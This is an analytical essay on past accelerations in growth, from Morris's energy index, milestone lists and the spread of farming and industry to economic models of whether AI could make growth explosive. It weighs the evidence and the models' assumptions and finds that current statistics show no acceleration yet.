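The early figures depend more on the idea of acceleration than they appear to. Morris is fairly confident about his figure for foragers in 14,000 BC, because anthropologists have measured energy use among modern foragers. His next reasonably secure figure is 23,000 kilocalories for 500 BC. Steady growth of 0.013% a year would connect the two. He rejects a steady rate because archaeological remains suggest faster change later on, but he admits he has "no fixed points" in between.

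He does have evidence that people came to use more energy. At Abu Hureyra in Syria, excavators found a solid mudbrick house from about 8000 BC above the postholes of flimsy huts 4,000 years older. Later houses were larger still, and pottery, copper tools and temples followed. But these finds don't show how many kilocalories a house or a pot represents.

Whether growth sped up around 5000 BC depends on one estimate of energy use. The geoscientist Earl Cook estimated in 1971 that early farmers used 12,000 kilocalories, a figure Morris takes to refer to southwest Asia around 5000 BC. Morris prefers 8,000, partly because Cook's figure would make growth slow down afterwards or push later figures implausibly high. With 8,000, growth nearly triples, from 0.009% a year before 5000 BC to 0.027% between then and 1300 BC. With 12,000, it falls slightly, from 0.018% to 0.016% (author's arithmetic). Morris's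 reasons are sensible, but he chose the lower estimate partly because it fits a rising growth rate, so it is not evidence that growth sped up.

The Roman figure also includes a large guess. Morris "suspects" rather than calculates that Romans used four times as much non-food energy as food energy. Walter Scheidel and Steven Friesen's estimate of the Roman Empire's output is equivalent to about 6,000 to 14,000 kilocalories per person per working day. Morris argues that such estimates are too low for Italy because they average over the whole empire and leave out most firewood and building material. Shipwrecks and lead pollution from smelting both peak in Roman times, which supports high consumption.

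He replies to critics that any index like this will contain mistakes, and the question is whether they are large enough to change the shape of history it shows. He puts his margin of error at probably less than 10% and certainly less than 20%. If he had underrated the West and overrated the East by 20%, Rome in AD 1 would have scored only five points below industrial Japan in 1900, which he considers impossible.

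This is a fair test of his claims about East and West, but it cannot test acceleration, because raising every Western score by 20% leaves all the growth rates unchanged. In a more relevant check, he halves the growth in energy use during the first millennium BC and doubles it between AD 700 and 1500. Even then, growth from AD 1 to 1500 is only about a third as fast as in the previous 3,000 years (author's arithmetic), so the long pause does not depend on an inflated figure for Rome.

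The Eastern scores provide a second case, since farming began separately in China. *The West and the East* (2013) finds the Eastern and Western curves so close that the differences between them are unlikely to have been decisive. Energy use in the East also grew about four times as fast between 3000 BC and AD 1 as in the seven millennia before (author's arithmetic). But one scholar made both sets of estimates, with similar assumptions, so the two cases are not fully independent.

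### What equal weights do

Morris gives the four parts equal weight because he sees no obvious reason to do otherwise. He adds that even if one part deserved more weight, there would be no reason to think the same weights held for 16,000 years. Kwak (2011) objects that this amounts to admitting that no weighting could be meaningful over such a long period.

Before 1800 the weights hardly affect the result, because energy makes up most of the score. Rome scores less than a fifth of a point for war-making and information technology combined, while the modern West scores 500. Morris considers using energy alone and finds that the graph would look broadly similar. He decides against it because the other three parts grew much faster than energy in the twentieth century, so a graph of energy alone would distort the shape of history.

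Whether social development was still accelerating in the twentieth century depends on how many points a nuclear weapon or a computer is worth. The total score grew by 1.2% a year in the nineteenth century and 1.7% a year in the twentieth. If only energy and city size count, growth slowed from 1.2% to 0.9% (author's arithmetic). Morris expects both regions to reach at least 5,000 points by 2100. For the West, that would mean growth of about 1.7% a year, the same rate as in the twentieth century.

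### Six measures of wellbeing

*How big a deal was the Industrial Revolution?* (Luke Muehlhauser, 2017) compares six measures of human wellbeing and power from 1000 BC to AD 2000: life expectancy, income per person, extreme poverty, energy capture, war-making capacity and the share of people living in democracies. All six improve sharply soon after 1800, and no other change in recorded history is nearly as large. Even the Black Death, which Muehlhauser estimates killed almost 10% of the world's people, had no lasting effect on any of these measures.

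Life expectancy may have varied by about five years before industrialization, but by 2000 it was some 36 years above its earlier peak. Muehlhauser uses such comparisons to argue that possible future events can also differ enormously in importance. A cure for cancer would add only 2.83 years to American life expectancy, and he expects AI that could do most human work to matter far more than such a cure.

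The six measures are not independent evidence. Energy and war-making both come from Morris. Income comes from DeLong and includes his extra factor of four for new products, so it rises more than thirtyfold after 1800 instead of about eightfold (author's arithmetic). For life expectancy and poverty, Muehlhauser drew gently sloping lines through the earlier centuries to represent what historians believe. His figure for democracy is zero before 1800 because the database he used starts in that year.

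The sudden improvement is real, since the records of the rise are much better than those of the period before it. But the flat lines before the rise cannot show whether growth had already been speeding up. The graph also uses linear scales, on which steady exponential growth looks flat for a long time and then rises steeply. And richer people tend to live longer and use more energy, so several of the lines probably rose together because of a single change. The comparison is strong evidence that the Industrial Revolution mattered in many ways, but it adds only one case to the history of accelerations.

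### Milestones since the Big Bang

Some writers look for acceleration over billions of years by counting major events. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), the inventor Ray Kurzweil plots milestones such as the first cells, the first mammals, language, farming and the computer. One axis shows how long ago each milestone happened and the other shows the time until the next one, both on logarithmic scales. The points fall close to a straight line, and the gaps between milestones shrink from billions of years to a few decades.

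The physicist Theodore Modis had combined several lists into 28 milestones in *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change* (2002). He defined the importance of a milestone as

importance = increase in complexity × time until the next milestone

and assumed that all 28 were equally important. A milestone followed by a gap half as long must then have added twice as much complexity. The acceleration of complexity follows directly from the shrinking gaps and the assumption of equal importance, without anyone measuring complexity. Modis himself expected complexity to follow an S-shaped curve and its growth to slow down.

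The Russian physicist Alexander Panov made a separate list of events from the origin of life to 1991, when the Soviet bloc broke up and information networks spread around the world. Each gap between events is about 2.7 times shorter than the one before. If the gaps kept shrinking at this rate, infinitely many would fit into a finite time, which he calculated would end around 2004.

Andrey Korotayev reanalyzed both lists in *The 21st Century Singularity and its Big History Implications* (2018). He fitted the number of milestones per year with

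milestones per year = C / (t* − t)

where t is the date, C is a constant and t* is the date when the rate becomes infinite. The formula has the same shape as the doomsday equation. He found a t* of 2029 for the list that Modis and Kurzweil used, and 2027 for Panov's. Korotayev does not expect infinitely fast change. He thinks these dates mark the point at which the long acceleration turns into a slowdown.

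### A list that thins out with age

People remember recent events in finer detail than old ones. A historian might count the telephone, the transistor and the internet as three milestones but treat ten million years of worm evolution as one. This habit alone can produce the straight line.

Suppose an author picks one milestone from each step of a scale that goes back in factors of ten: 10 years ago, 100 years ago, 1,000 years ago and so on, up to a billion. Part of the list looks like this:

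| Milestone | Time until the next milestone |
|---|---|
| 1,000,000,000 years ago | 900,000,000 years |
| 1,000,000 years ago | 900,000 years |
| 1,000 years ago | 900 years |
| 100 years ago | 90 years |

The gap is always 90% of the milestone's age, so the points lie exactly on a straight line on logarithmic scales, whatever happened in history.

The same line can appear even if nothing ever sped up. Suppose one important event has happened every year for four billion years, and an event's chance of getting onto the list is 1 divided by its age in years. On average the list will have about 22 milestones, with about 2.3 for each tenfold step back in time (author's arithmetic). Panov's list has about the same length and density. The author chose this rule to produce a list like Panov's, but any rule that makes the chance inversely proportional to age gives the same line with more or fewer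 points.

Jürgen Schmidhuber, an AI researcher who had noticed a similar pattern of shrinking gaps, raised this possibility himself in 2006. He suggested that societies may devote about the same amount of memory to stretches of the past that get longer the further back they go.

Defenders reply that different people's lists agree. Kurzweil plots fifteen lists, from sources that include the astronomer Carl Sagan and the *Encyclopaedia Britannica*, and Korotayev stresses that Panov worked independently of Kurzweil. This is a good answer to the charge that one enthusiast picked convenient events, but it does not address the bias towards recent events, because all these authors lived at about the same time and learned much the same history. A list made in 1900 with the same bias would have pointed to a date near 1900.

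The date also depends heavily on the method, since Panov got 2004 and Korotayev got 2027 from the same list. On a scale of billions of years, moving the end date by two decades noticeably shifts only the last few points. Those points also depend most on judgement. One of them is the end of the Soviet bloc, which few biologists would consider comparable to the origin of life.

A fairer test would be to predict milestones and then see whether they arrive. If the end date is 2027 and each gap is 2.7 times shorter than the last, the milestones after 1991 should have come in about 2013, 2022 and 2025 (author's arithmetic). But unless somebody decides in advance what counts as a milestone, an important event can be found for almost any year. For example, a supporter could match the second date to the release of ChatGPT in November 2022.

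### Brains and biodiversity

Measuring one quantity over time avoids having to choose milestones. Hanson's estimate that the largest animal brains doubled in size every 34 million years is based on a 1983 study by the palaeontologist Dale Russell. Over 550 million years, that rate implies a 65,000-fold increase.

The trend in brain size is roughly exponential, without the acceleration that the milestones suggest. On the milestone line, the gaps between milestones should have become about 275 times shorter between 550 million and 2 million years ago (author's arithmetic), but in Hanson's account brains kept growing at about the same rate. This contradicts the idea that everything in natural history sped up together. It fits Hanson's growth modes better, in which growth had one steady rate before people and another, about 150 times faster, among foragers.

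But brain size has its own selection problem. Humans owe their success to their brains, so brain size is an obvious trait for us to measure, and a biologist interested in speed or eyesight might have found a different trend. The record for the largest brain so far also can never fall, and it can rise even if most animals' brains stay the same size.

The number of living species may have grown more hyperbolically. Grinin, Markov and Korotayev (2014), in *Mathematical Modeling of Biological and Social Evolutionary Macrotrends*, argue that more species create more complex ecological communities, which let still more species coexist. They modelled this feedback on the one between population and technology.

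The comparison shows that similar mathematics can describe very different processes, but it is weak evidence that one law governs both, because their causes differ. Grinin and colleagues point out that societies can copy one another's innovations and change on purpose, while animals do not pass on what they learn through their genes. The fossil record also has a bias much like that of the milestone lists. Young rocks are more common and better preserved than old ones, so palaeontologists find more of the species that lived recently.

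## Where past accelerations began and how they spread

Farming and industry both began in small areas and took centuries or millennia to reach most people. During that time, fast-growing and slow-growing economies coexisted. If AI spread the same way, it could transform a few places long before it changed world statistics.

### Many beginnings for farming, one for industry

*Let's go fishing*, a study of how small-scale societies get their food, counts at least eleven regions where people independently domesticated plants or animals. Other researchers have proposed several more, and each region may contain more than one place of origin. The earliest domestic cereals are about 11,000 to 12,000 years old. People in Mexico domesticated maize about 9,000 years ago, and the dates in *Advances in Genomics Approaches Shed Light on Crop Domestication* imply that the crop took about 2,500 years to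 reach South America.

A crop could also be present for thousands of years before it changed how most people lived. *Dairying and the evolution and consequences of lactase persistence in humans* dates the earliest domestic rice in South Asia to 9,000 years ago, but people there became fully dependent on farming only within the last 4,000 years.

Many groups invented farming separately, so it would probably have appeared even if any one of them had failed. There is no similar evidence that industry would have appeared without Britain, because Britain's example reached other countries before any of them had industrialized on their own.

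### A kilometre a year across Europe

In 1971 Albert Ammerman and Luca Cavalli-Sforza plotted the dates of 53 early farming sites in Europe against their distance from the Near East. They found that farming had advanced by about 1 km a year. Pinhasi, Fort and Ammerman repeated the analysis with 735 sites in *Tracing the Origin and Spread of Agriculture in Europe* (2005) and found a rate of 0.6 to 1.3 km a year. At that pace, farming took more than 3,000 years to reach north-west Europe.

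Migration alone could produce this speed. If farmers have many children and some of them settle a little further on, the edge of the farmed area moves outwards at

speed = √(a × m / T) / (1 + a × T / 2)

where a is population growth per year at the edge, m is the average squared distance that people move in a generation, and T is the length of a generation. The second part slows the advance because children stay with their parents until they grow up. With growth of 3.2% a year, 1,550 km² per generation and generations of 32 years, the speed is 0.8 km a year (author's arithmetic, using the middle of Pinhasi and colleagues' ranges).

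Europe's early farming population grew by about 0.04% a year over the long run. At that rate, farming would have taken more than 20,000 years to spread 3,000 km (author's arithmetic), so the population at the edge of the farmed area must have grown far faster.

### Migrants and imitators

Ancient DNA shows that Europe's early farmers had mostly non-local ancestry. If farming had spread there mainly because foragers copied their neighbours, these farmers should have descended mostly from local foragers. Tsoupas, Reyna-Blanco and colleagues (2025), in *Local increases in admixture with hunter-gatherers followed the initial expansion*, describe farmers moving into Europe from western Anatolia and the Aegean, starting about 8,600 years ago.

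In *Modeling the European Neolithic expansion suggests predominant within-group mating*, LaPolice, Williams and Huber (2025) estimated how often foragers took up farming by imitation. They simulated farmers and foragers on a map of Europe and compared the results with the DNA of 618 ancient people. In the simulation that fit best, only about one farmer in a thousand converted a forager each year, which made farming spread about 0.5% faster. With three times as many conversions, farmers from Anatolia would have contributed less than half of the ancestry across most of a simplified map, whereas their actual share was above 75% throughout Europe.

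Small amounts of imitation matter so much for ancestry because foragers who take up farming have farming children, who join the advance. The simulations also show that the speed of the advance is a poor guide to how much foragers imitated farmers. This weakens the conclusion of *Demic and cultural diffusion propagated the Neolithic transition* (Fort, 2015), which used local speeds to argue that imitation carried farming into northern Europe and the Alps. But some regional differences may be real, since *The ancient cline of haplogroup K* cites DNA evidence that imitation mattered more in Scandinavia and the Paris Basin.

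Foragers lived alongside farmers for many generations, in some places for thousands of years, and Tsoupas and colleagues find that the two groups mixed more as time passed. *Admixture as a source for HLA variation in Neolithic European farming communities* compares populations in which forager ancestry rises from 6% among early farmers to 35% among late ones. In Anatolia itself, local foragers had taken up farming. People who lived near the origins of farming had a better chance of joining the new economy than those who encountered it after it had grown.

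### From Britain to China

Industry spread mostly by imitation. Belgium, France, the German states and the United States began to industrialize in the first half of the nineteenth century, and Japan did so after the Meiji Restoration of 1868. South Korea and Taiwan followed from the 1960s, and China's rapid growth began with the reforms of 1978. Maddison's estimates give these growth rates (author's arithmetic):

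| Country | Period | Growth of income per person, per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | 1820 to 1870 | 1.3% | 55 years |
| Germany | 1870 to 1913 | 1.6% | 43 years |
| United States | 1870 to 1913 | 1.8% | 39 years |
| Japan | 1870 to 1913 | 1.5% | 47 years |
| Japan | 1950 to 1973 | 8.1% | 9 years |
| South Korea | 1973 to 1990 | 6.8% | 10 years |
| China | 1978 to 2003 | 6.6% | 11 years |

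Countries that industrialized after Britain could grow much faster than it had because they were catching up by copying existing methods. Part of world growth since 1950 came from this copying and will end when these countries run out of methods to copy.

### Shorter lags and a wider gap

In *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?*, Comin and Mestieri (2017) measured how 25 technologies spread through 139 countries. They distinguished the adoption lag, which is the time between a technology's invention and its arrival in a country, from the intensity of use, which is how much of the technology the country eventually uses relative to the size of its economy.

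The average lag was 42 years, but it ranged from 130 years for mechanical spindles to 6 for the internet. The table shows their fitted trends for Maddison's "Western" countries, which include Japan, and for everyone else (author's arithmetic):

| Year of invention | Lag in Western countries | Lag elsewhere | Intensity of use elsewhere, compared with the West |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1820 | 37 years | 79 years | 55% |
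| 1900 | 20 years | 34 years | 37% |
| 1983 | 11 years | 14 years | 24% |

New technologies now reach poor countries almost as soon as rich ones, but poor countries have fallen further behind in how much they use them. Part of the fall in adoption lags is an artifact of the data, since nobody could yet have observed a fifty-year lag for something invented in 1983. This doesn't explain the widening gap in use.

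Average income in Western countries was 1.9 times that in the rest of the world in 1820 and 7.2 times in 2000. A difference in growth of only about 0.7 percentage points a year over those 180 years is enough to produce this increase (author's arithmetic). In Comin and Mestieri's model, the spread of technology accounts for about three quarters of it. The model attributes much of the nineteenth-century divergence to technologies arriving later outside the West, and most of the twentieth-century divergence to their being used less there after they arrived. Comin and Mestieri do not try to explain why use stayed low.

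### Hanson on who gained

Hanson argues that those who started each new growth mode gained a smaller advantage than those who started the one before. In Overcoming Bias' *History of Transition Inequality*, he measures this by descent. He estimates that incoming farmers contributed 20% to 50% of the later population in Europe, Africa and Bali, while locals who adapted in time contributed the rest. For industry, he notes that Western Europe had 18% of the world's population in 1500 and thinks it unlikely that more than half of people today descend from that group. He concludes that its share grew less than 2.5-fold, although 50% divided by 18% is about 2.8.

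His estimate for farming in Europe now looks much too low. According to *Local ancestry inference identifies robust evidence of selection in Neolithic Europe*, farmers from Anatolia account for about 80% of the ancestry of Europe's mixed farming populations. The higher figure helps his argument because it makes the advantage from farming larger relative to the advantage from industry.

The bigger problem is that counting descendants measures most of what early farmers gained, because their economy was Malthusian, but leaves out the higher incomes of industrial countries after 1800. Hanson concedes that Western Europe gained more in GDP.

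Measuring gains by descent also misses political power, as one of Hanson's readers objected. Europeans began to conquer the Americas long before they industrialized, so that conquest is weak evidence about the effects of industry. But in the nineteenth century, industrial countries used steamships, railways and modern guns to take control of most of Africa and much of Asia. Many of the conquered populations kept growing, so they lost little by Hanson's measure even though foreigners ruled them. The first countries to industrialize gained a great deal of income and power, so Hanson's claim that inequality declined steadily is wrong by those measures.

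Overcoming Bias' *Outside View of Singularity* gives three reasons why advantages might still shrink:

- Each doubling of the economy now takes fewer generations, so one group has less time to outbreed another. With generations of 25 years, a doubling took about 9,200 generations for foragers and 36 for farmers, and takes less than one today (author's arithmetic).
- People have become better at sharing information, so others can copy an innovation before its inventors displace them.
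- Economies depend on one another over larger areas. Britain gained little compared with the rest of Western Europe, but Western Europe gained much more compared with outsiders.

Hanson infers that the next transition would bring only moderate inequality, with no chance for "a basement AI taking over the world". The argument from generations is the weakest when applied to AI, because people could copy a program many times within a very short doubling time. Adoption lags have fallen, which supports the argument from shared information. But a reader pointed out that a company can keep an AI's code on its own servers, whereas rivals could study a crop or a machine. Close trade doesn't always prevent large gaps either, since India traded heavily with Britain and still fell far behind.

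Faster growth also widens the gap that a given delay creates. If two countries follow the same path six years apart, the leader is 19% richer at 3% growth and almost five times as rich at 30%. If output doubled every month, a one-year delay would make the leader's economy 4,096 times as large as the follower's (author's arithmetic). Lags would have to shrink as fast as doubling times to keep the gap from widening.

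In *Flexible Law Wins*, on Overcoming Bias, Hanson writes that large inequalities are still likely and that where a technology originates may matter less than people in the industry assume. He expects the gains to go first to places with the necessary inputs, strong demand and laws that can change quickly.

### What world output would miss

A new growth mode could therefore be well under way in one country or firm while world output barely moved. Suppose a sector makes up 0.1% of the world economy and doubles every year, while everything else grows by 3%. It becomes larger than the rest of the economy after t years, where

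0.001 × 2^t = 0.999 × 1.03^t

so t = ln 999 / ln (2 / 1.03), or about 10.4 years. The table shows what happens before then (author's arithmetic):

| Years from now | Sector's share of output | World growth over the following year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | 3.1% |
| 3 | 0.7% | 3.7% |
| 5 | 2.7% | 5.6% |
| 7 | 9.4% | 12% |
| 9 | 28% | 30% |
| 10 | 43% | 45% |
| 11 | 60% | 61% |

For the first three years, the sector adds less to world growth than an ordinary good year might. Growth then goes from slightly unusual to explosive in about six years. If the sector started at 0.001% of output, the same acceleration would happen about seven years later, and world statistics would give no useful warning for most of that time.

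If an acceleration began in one country, national figures would show it sooner than world figures. A country with 4% of world output whose annual growth rose from 3% to 30% would raise world growth by only 1.1 percentage points (author's arithmetic), but the jump would be obvious in its own statistics.

Watching small sectors for signs of an acceleration produces too many false alarms, because most industries that double every year soon slow down. Growth in physical quantities can be especially misleading. Hanson notes in IEEE Spectrum that people using word processors and spreadsheets noticed only small improvements each time computing power doubled. If prices fall as fast as quantities rise, a sector's share of spending stays the same. A rapidly rising share of spending is therefore a better warning sign than rapid growth in computing power.

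## Whether AI could restart the acceleration

Whether a small AI sector could speed up the whole economy depends on what it sells. If it sells better tools, it will probably help keep growth near its usual rate, as electricity and computers did. If it sells AI workers, it could restore a feedback loop that ended when families became smaller, in which a richer economy has more workers and more workers produce more ideas.

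### Output that can buy workers

Today a richer economy can easily add machines but not people. A standard formula shows why this limits growth:

Y = A × K^α × L^(1−α)

Here A is technology, K is capital such as machines and buildings, L is labour, and α is capital's share of income, about a third. If K doubles and L stays the same, output rises by only 26%, because there are no extra people to run the extra machines. If some of the machines can do everything people do, doubling them doubles labour too, so output doubles. The economy can then add still more machines without running short of workers.

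In Davidson's 2021 report, the key condition for explosive growth is that capital can effectively substitute for labour. Improvements in technology then add to the growth from accumulating capital, so a larger economy can grow faster, as in Kremer's model.

Hanson's *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence* (2001) estimated how much faster the economy could grow with machine intelligence. In the model, firms build machine workers as long as the machines earn more than they cost, so wages eventually fall along with the price of computers. This is very close to the Malthusian economy, in which extra output led to population growth and wages stayed low. But people could still get richer if they kept a constant share of the capital.

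Growth in the simplest version of the model is

growth = (g + l × n + c × p) / (1 − k − c)

where g is general technological progress, n is population growth and p is the rate at which computer prices fall. The weights l, c and k measure how much human labour, computers and other capital contribute to output. Before machine intelligence, Hanson sets them at 0.25, 0.02 and 0.5. Afterwards, computers take over labour's weight, so l is 0 and c is 0.27. With computer prices halving every two years, growth jumps from 4.3% to 45% a year, and the economy doubles every 18 months.

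The jump depends almost entirely on the price of computers (the last two rows are author's arithmetic):

| Computer prices | Growth before machine intelligence | Growth after |
|---|---|---|
| Halve every 2 years | 4.3% | 45% |
| Halve every 4 years | 3.6% | 25% |
| Stay the same | 2.9% | 4.3% |

Replacing workers is not enough to make growth explosive in this version, because Hanson cautiously assumes that doubling every input less than doubles output. He also assumes that technology improves at a fixed rate. When he lets it improve with experience instead, lowering the weight of human labour from 0.25 to 0.24 makes growth accelerate without limit. His main estimate is still a doubling time of 18 months, far longer than the weeks he gets from past growth modes.

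### How much work machines would have to do

Aghion, Jones and Jones, in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, examine production and research separately. If machines do all the work of production but research continues at its old pace, then

growth = g + s × A − δ

where A is now the yearly output from each dollar of machines, g is how fast A improves, s is the share of output that the economy invests, and δ is the share of machines that wear out each year. Suppose $100 of machines produce $40 a year, A improves by 1% a year, s is 20% and δ is 5%. Growth is then 4% at first, 12% after 70 years and 28% after 140 years (author's arithmetic). It accelerates without limit, but nobody alive at the start would see explosive growth.

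Machines that do research could speed this up. If more of one task can make up fairly easily for less of another, growth explodes in a simplified version of Aghion and colleagues' model when

b / (β × (1 − a)) is greater than 1

Here a is the share of production that machines do, b is the share of research that they do, and β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. With the estimate of 3 for β by Bloom and colleagues, the results are (author's arithmetic):

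| Production done by machines | Research done by machines | Value of the formula |
|---|---|---|
| One third | One third | 0.17 |
| One third | All | 0.5 |
| Three quarters | Three quarters | 1 |
| 90% | 90% | 3 |

In this model, automating all research would not be enough to make growth explode if people still did two thirds of the work of production, because the economy could not build research machines fast enough to make up for new ideas becoming harder to find. But growth would explode once machines did more than three quarters of the work in both research and production. Harder ideas therefore raise the amount of automation needed for an explosion but do not make one impossible.

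Research might also be easier for AI than for people. Human researchers need more and more training to reach the frontier of their fields, whereas an AI could absorb much more of what is already known. This would not help if the easy discoveries have already been made. Aghion and colleagues compare research to fishing in a pond, where greater skill doesn't increase the number of fish.

### The time round the loop

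A child takes about twenty years to become a worker, while an existing AI program can be running on another computer within hours. The supply of AI workers therefore depends on chips and electricity, which take longer to produce than a copy. Making a better AI also takes time, because it requires experiments and training runs. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) examines these delays for AI systems that help to design their successors.

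In some of the models he reviews, AI researchers make AI more efficient, so the same chips can run more AI researchers. Efficiency then grows faster and faster if doubling it again in the same amount of time takes less than twice as many researchers. Bloom and colleagues estimate that for the whole economy, each doubling takes eight times as many researchers as the last. For computer chips, it takes only about 16% more, if the 18-fold rise in researchers since the early 1970s accompanied about 20 doublings (author's arithmetic). AI could therefore improve explosively even if the rest of the economy did not. But the chip industry also needed ever more expensive factories, and AI software may not follow the same pattern as chips.

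These models often use the hyperbolic formula. Ord shows that the formula reaches infinity in a finite time because it treats improvement as continuous. Real AI systems improve in steps, because each system must be finished before it can help build the next. He calls the time from one system to the next the generation time.

Suppose an AI starts at a level of 1, and each generation adds the square of the current level. The level rises to 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and, after five generations, more than 3 million. Under the continuous version of the same rule, the level becomes infinite in the time of a single generation (author's arithmetic). If generations have a minimum length, only finitely many fit before any given date, so the level stays finite however much each one adds.

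For the level to become infinite by a finite date, the generation time would have to shrink towards zero quickly. If generations take 2 years, 1 year, 6 months and so on, infinitely many fit into 4 years. If they take 1 year, a half, a third, a quarter and so on, their total has no limit, and the level stays finite at every date. Ord proves that infinite growth by some date requires both a finite total for the generation times and an unlimited total for the improvements, though each improvement can be smaller than the last.

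A large class of curves lies between exponential and hyperbolic growth. Their growth rate keeps rising, but they stay finite at every date. In double exponential growth, for example, the level can square in each equal period, going from 10 to 100, then 10,000, then 100 million. Such curves require an unusual formula if improvement is continuous, but Ord finds that increasing returns normally produce them if improvement comes in separate generations.

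He expects a minimum generation time because some steps are hard to shorten. Redesigning the software around an AI model can take seconds, but training a better model takes months, and replacing the most advanced chip-making technology takes decades. He finds it quite plausible that AI will first improve at the pace of human research. Progress would then speed up as AI takes over the work and shortens each generation, settle at a much faster constant rate, and finally slow as AI approaches some ceiling.

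This path looks more like a change between Hanson's growth modes than a hyperbola. The new growth rate depends on the minimum time between AI generations. If each generation doubles the AI's ability, a one-year minimum gives a doubling each year, and a three-month minimum gives a sixteen-fold improvement each year. We can't infer the minimum from past growth rates.

Ord's result weakens forecasts that treat the date at which a hyperbola reaches infinity as meaningful, but it does little to rule out explosive growth. An economy growing by 30% a year takes more than two years to double, which is longer than many of the delays in AI research. Ord also points out that if AI made research ten times as fast, ten years of progress would take one, even if the shape of the curve stayed the same.

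Physical work has its own feedback loop, in which robots build more robots. Zaccone, Tunstall and Ausubel (2026), in *When will androids outnumber humans?*, distinguish robots that people build from robots that other robots build. The second kind multiply on their own only if each one produces more than one replacement before it wears out. A robot that lasts ten years would have to do more than a tenth of the work of making a new robot each year, including the mining, chip-making and transport. Their main scenario goes from about 10,000 humanoid robots in 2025 to a billion in 2050, or growth of almost 60% a year (author's arithmetic), but people still organise the factories, so the robots are not multiplying on their own.

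### Tasks that hold back the rest

The threshold of three quarters assumes that tasks can replace one another fairly easily, but Jones and Tonetti think they usually cannot. A builder with free, perfect drawings still has to lay the foundations, and more drawings can't replace missing concrete. Economists call such tasks weak links, because the slowest limits the whole process.

Suppose machines become infinitely productive at tasks that now account for a share s of output. If nothing else changes, total output is multiplied by

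(1 / (1 − s))^(σ / (1 − σ))

where σ is the elasticity of substitution between tasks. The lower it is, the less extra work on one task makes up for too little of another. The table shows the gain in output:

| Elasticity σ | Infinitely good software (2% of output) | Infinitely good at all work done at a computer (a third of output) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.7% | 14% |
| 0.5 | 2% | 50% |
| 0.75 | 6% | 238% |
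| 1 | unlimited | unlimited |

At Jones and Tonetti's preferred elasticity of 0.3, perfect automation of all cognitive work would raise output by slightly less than a fifth, or about nine years of ordinary growth. This calculation assumes the displaced workers stay idle. If they moved into the remaining human jobs and did them equally well, output would rise by almost 50% (author's arithmetic). Either change would be a one-time rise in output, not a higher growth rate.

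The full model also includes research and lets automation spread over time. It has two main versions. In the first, machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in American business since 1950, about 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people. Growth speeds up slowly, reaching 2.5% a year by 2075, and incomes in 2060 are only 13% higher than if growth had stayed constant. In the second, machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, 9.5 points a year faster than people. Growth passes 6% by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040, and incomes become infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people.

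If people must do even 3% of tasks forever, growth in either version eventually falls to about 0.5% a year, the rate at which Jones and Tonetti assume people improve. Hanson found a much smaller effect when he reserved some jobs for people. Leaving human labour with a fifth of its original weight lengthened his doubling time only from 18 to 27 months. The results differ because the elasticity in his model is 1, so when human work becomes scarce and expensive, firms use less of it and more of everything else. With an elasticity of 0.3, they can't substitute nearly as well, so most spending eventually goes to the scarce human tasks.

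History offers some support for the weak-links argument. As farming became vastly more productive, it shrank as a share of the economy, and total growth did not speed up to match. *A.I. and Our Economic Future* gives the more recent example of a desktop computer, which has 100 million times as many transistors as people had in the 1970s. Its user is not 100 million times as productive, because someone still has to decide what to calculate. But that decision is also cognitive work, which AI may learn to do. A sufficiently general AI could take over even the kinds of tasks that people were free to move into when past machines took over other work.

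The measurements behind the slow forecast are also uncertain. Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT to estimate how much work machines had taken over in each period, an approach they call a "heroic measurement". If machines actually took over work at half the estimated pace, the minimum estimate for how much faster machines improved than people falls from 3.6 percentage points a year to 0.1.

Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, attributes much of the disagreement about AI and growth to weak links, which economists consider serious constraints. But people who accept weak links can still disagree about how soon machines will do the last tasks. Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) predicts growth of at least 30% by 2040, compared with 13% in the fastest scenario of the version it discusses, because its author expects automation sooner.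 That expectation rests on a judgement about AI that the record of past growth cannot confirm.

### Physical limits and slow adoption

Some essential activities may be hard to improve even if AI does all the work. Aghion and colleagues note that computers have become about 100 billion times as fast since the Second World War, while power stations have become only modestly more efficient, because thermodynamics limits how much useful energy they can get from heat. A superintelligent AI would face the same limit. But an economy can still build more power stations, even if the efficiency of each one is limited. So although physical limits guarantee that explosive growth would end, they are a weaker reason to think it could never start.

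Slow adoption could limit growth sooner. In 1998, Hanson argued that the world takes a long time to absorb even very broad technologies such as the computer. Firms have to train people, build new equipment and reorganise around the technology, and any step that lags holds back the others. For example, he said that generating electricity for almost nothing would help consumers only a little, because most of their bill pays for delivery. He concluded that one new technology was unlikely to cause very fast growth soon, since it would have to improve almost every kind of capital.

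AI that can do most jobs comes closer to meeting this condition than any earlier invention, because nearly every industry uses labour. AI workers could also take over some of the training and reorganising that slowed adoption in the past. But Hanson's 2001 model doesn't test whether they would do so quickly enough, because it assumes that firms can build and deploy machine workers instantly. The model is therefore better evidence about growth after the change than about how long the change would take.

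Weak incentives could also slow growth. If AI makes each invention obsolete almost immediately, a company may earn too little from it to pay for the research. Aghion and colleagues show that growth could then taper off if some steps of research still need people. Governments or patent rules might solve this problem, so it is less fundamental than a shortage of energy or an essential task that machines can't do.

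### What the statistics can show so far

Part of the loop already exists. According to Ord, AI systems have designed faster algorithms, written code for new AI systems and run experiments to improve them. This is good evidence that AI can contribute to its own improvement, but such contributions can speed up research without starting a self-sustaining acceleration.

Productivity statistics show no clear break. US productivity grew by an estimated 1.9% in 2025, and world output is still growing by about 3% a year. In the fast version of Jones and Tonetti's model, growth is 4.2% a year when the simulation begins, so the United States is not on that path. Current growth is also far below a projection from past growth that Hanson cited in 2001, which gave around 2025 as the median date for the world economy to be doubling every one or two years.

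The slow version is much harder to test because growth would look the same for about the next 75 years whether machines eventually do everything or leave some tasks to people for good. Today's statistics are therefore strong evidence that explosive growth has not begun, but very weak evidence about whether it will.

Forecasts for the next decade have the same problem. Jones and Tonetti cite Daron Acemoglu's estimate that AI will add less than 0.1 percentage points a year to productivity growth, and a reply by Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel that puts the figure at 0.7. Conversable Economist also predicts a modest effect on growth for a decade or two. Even at the higher estimate, growth would rise only from about 2% to 2.7%. Americans would become noticeably richer within a generation, but growth could be that fast without any feedback from output to AI research.

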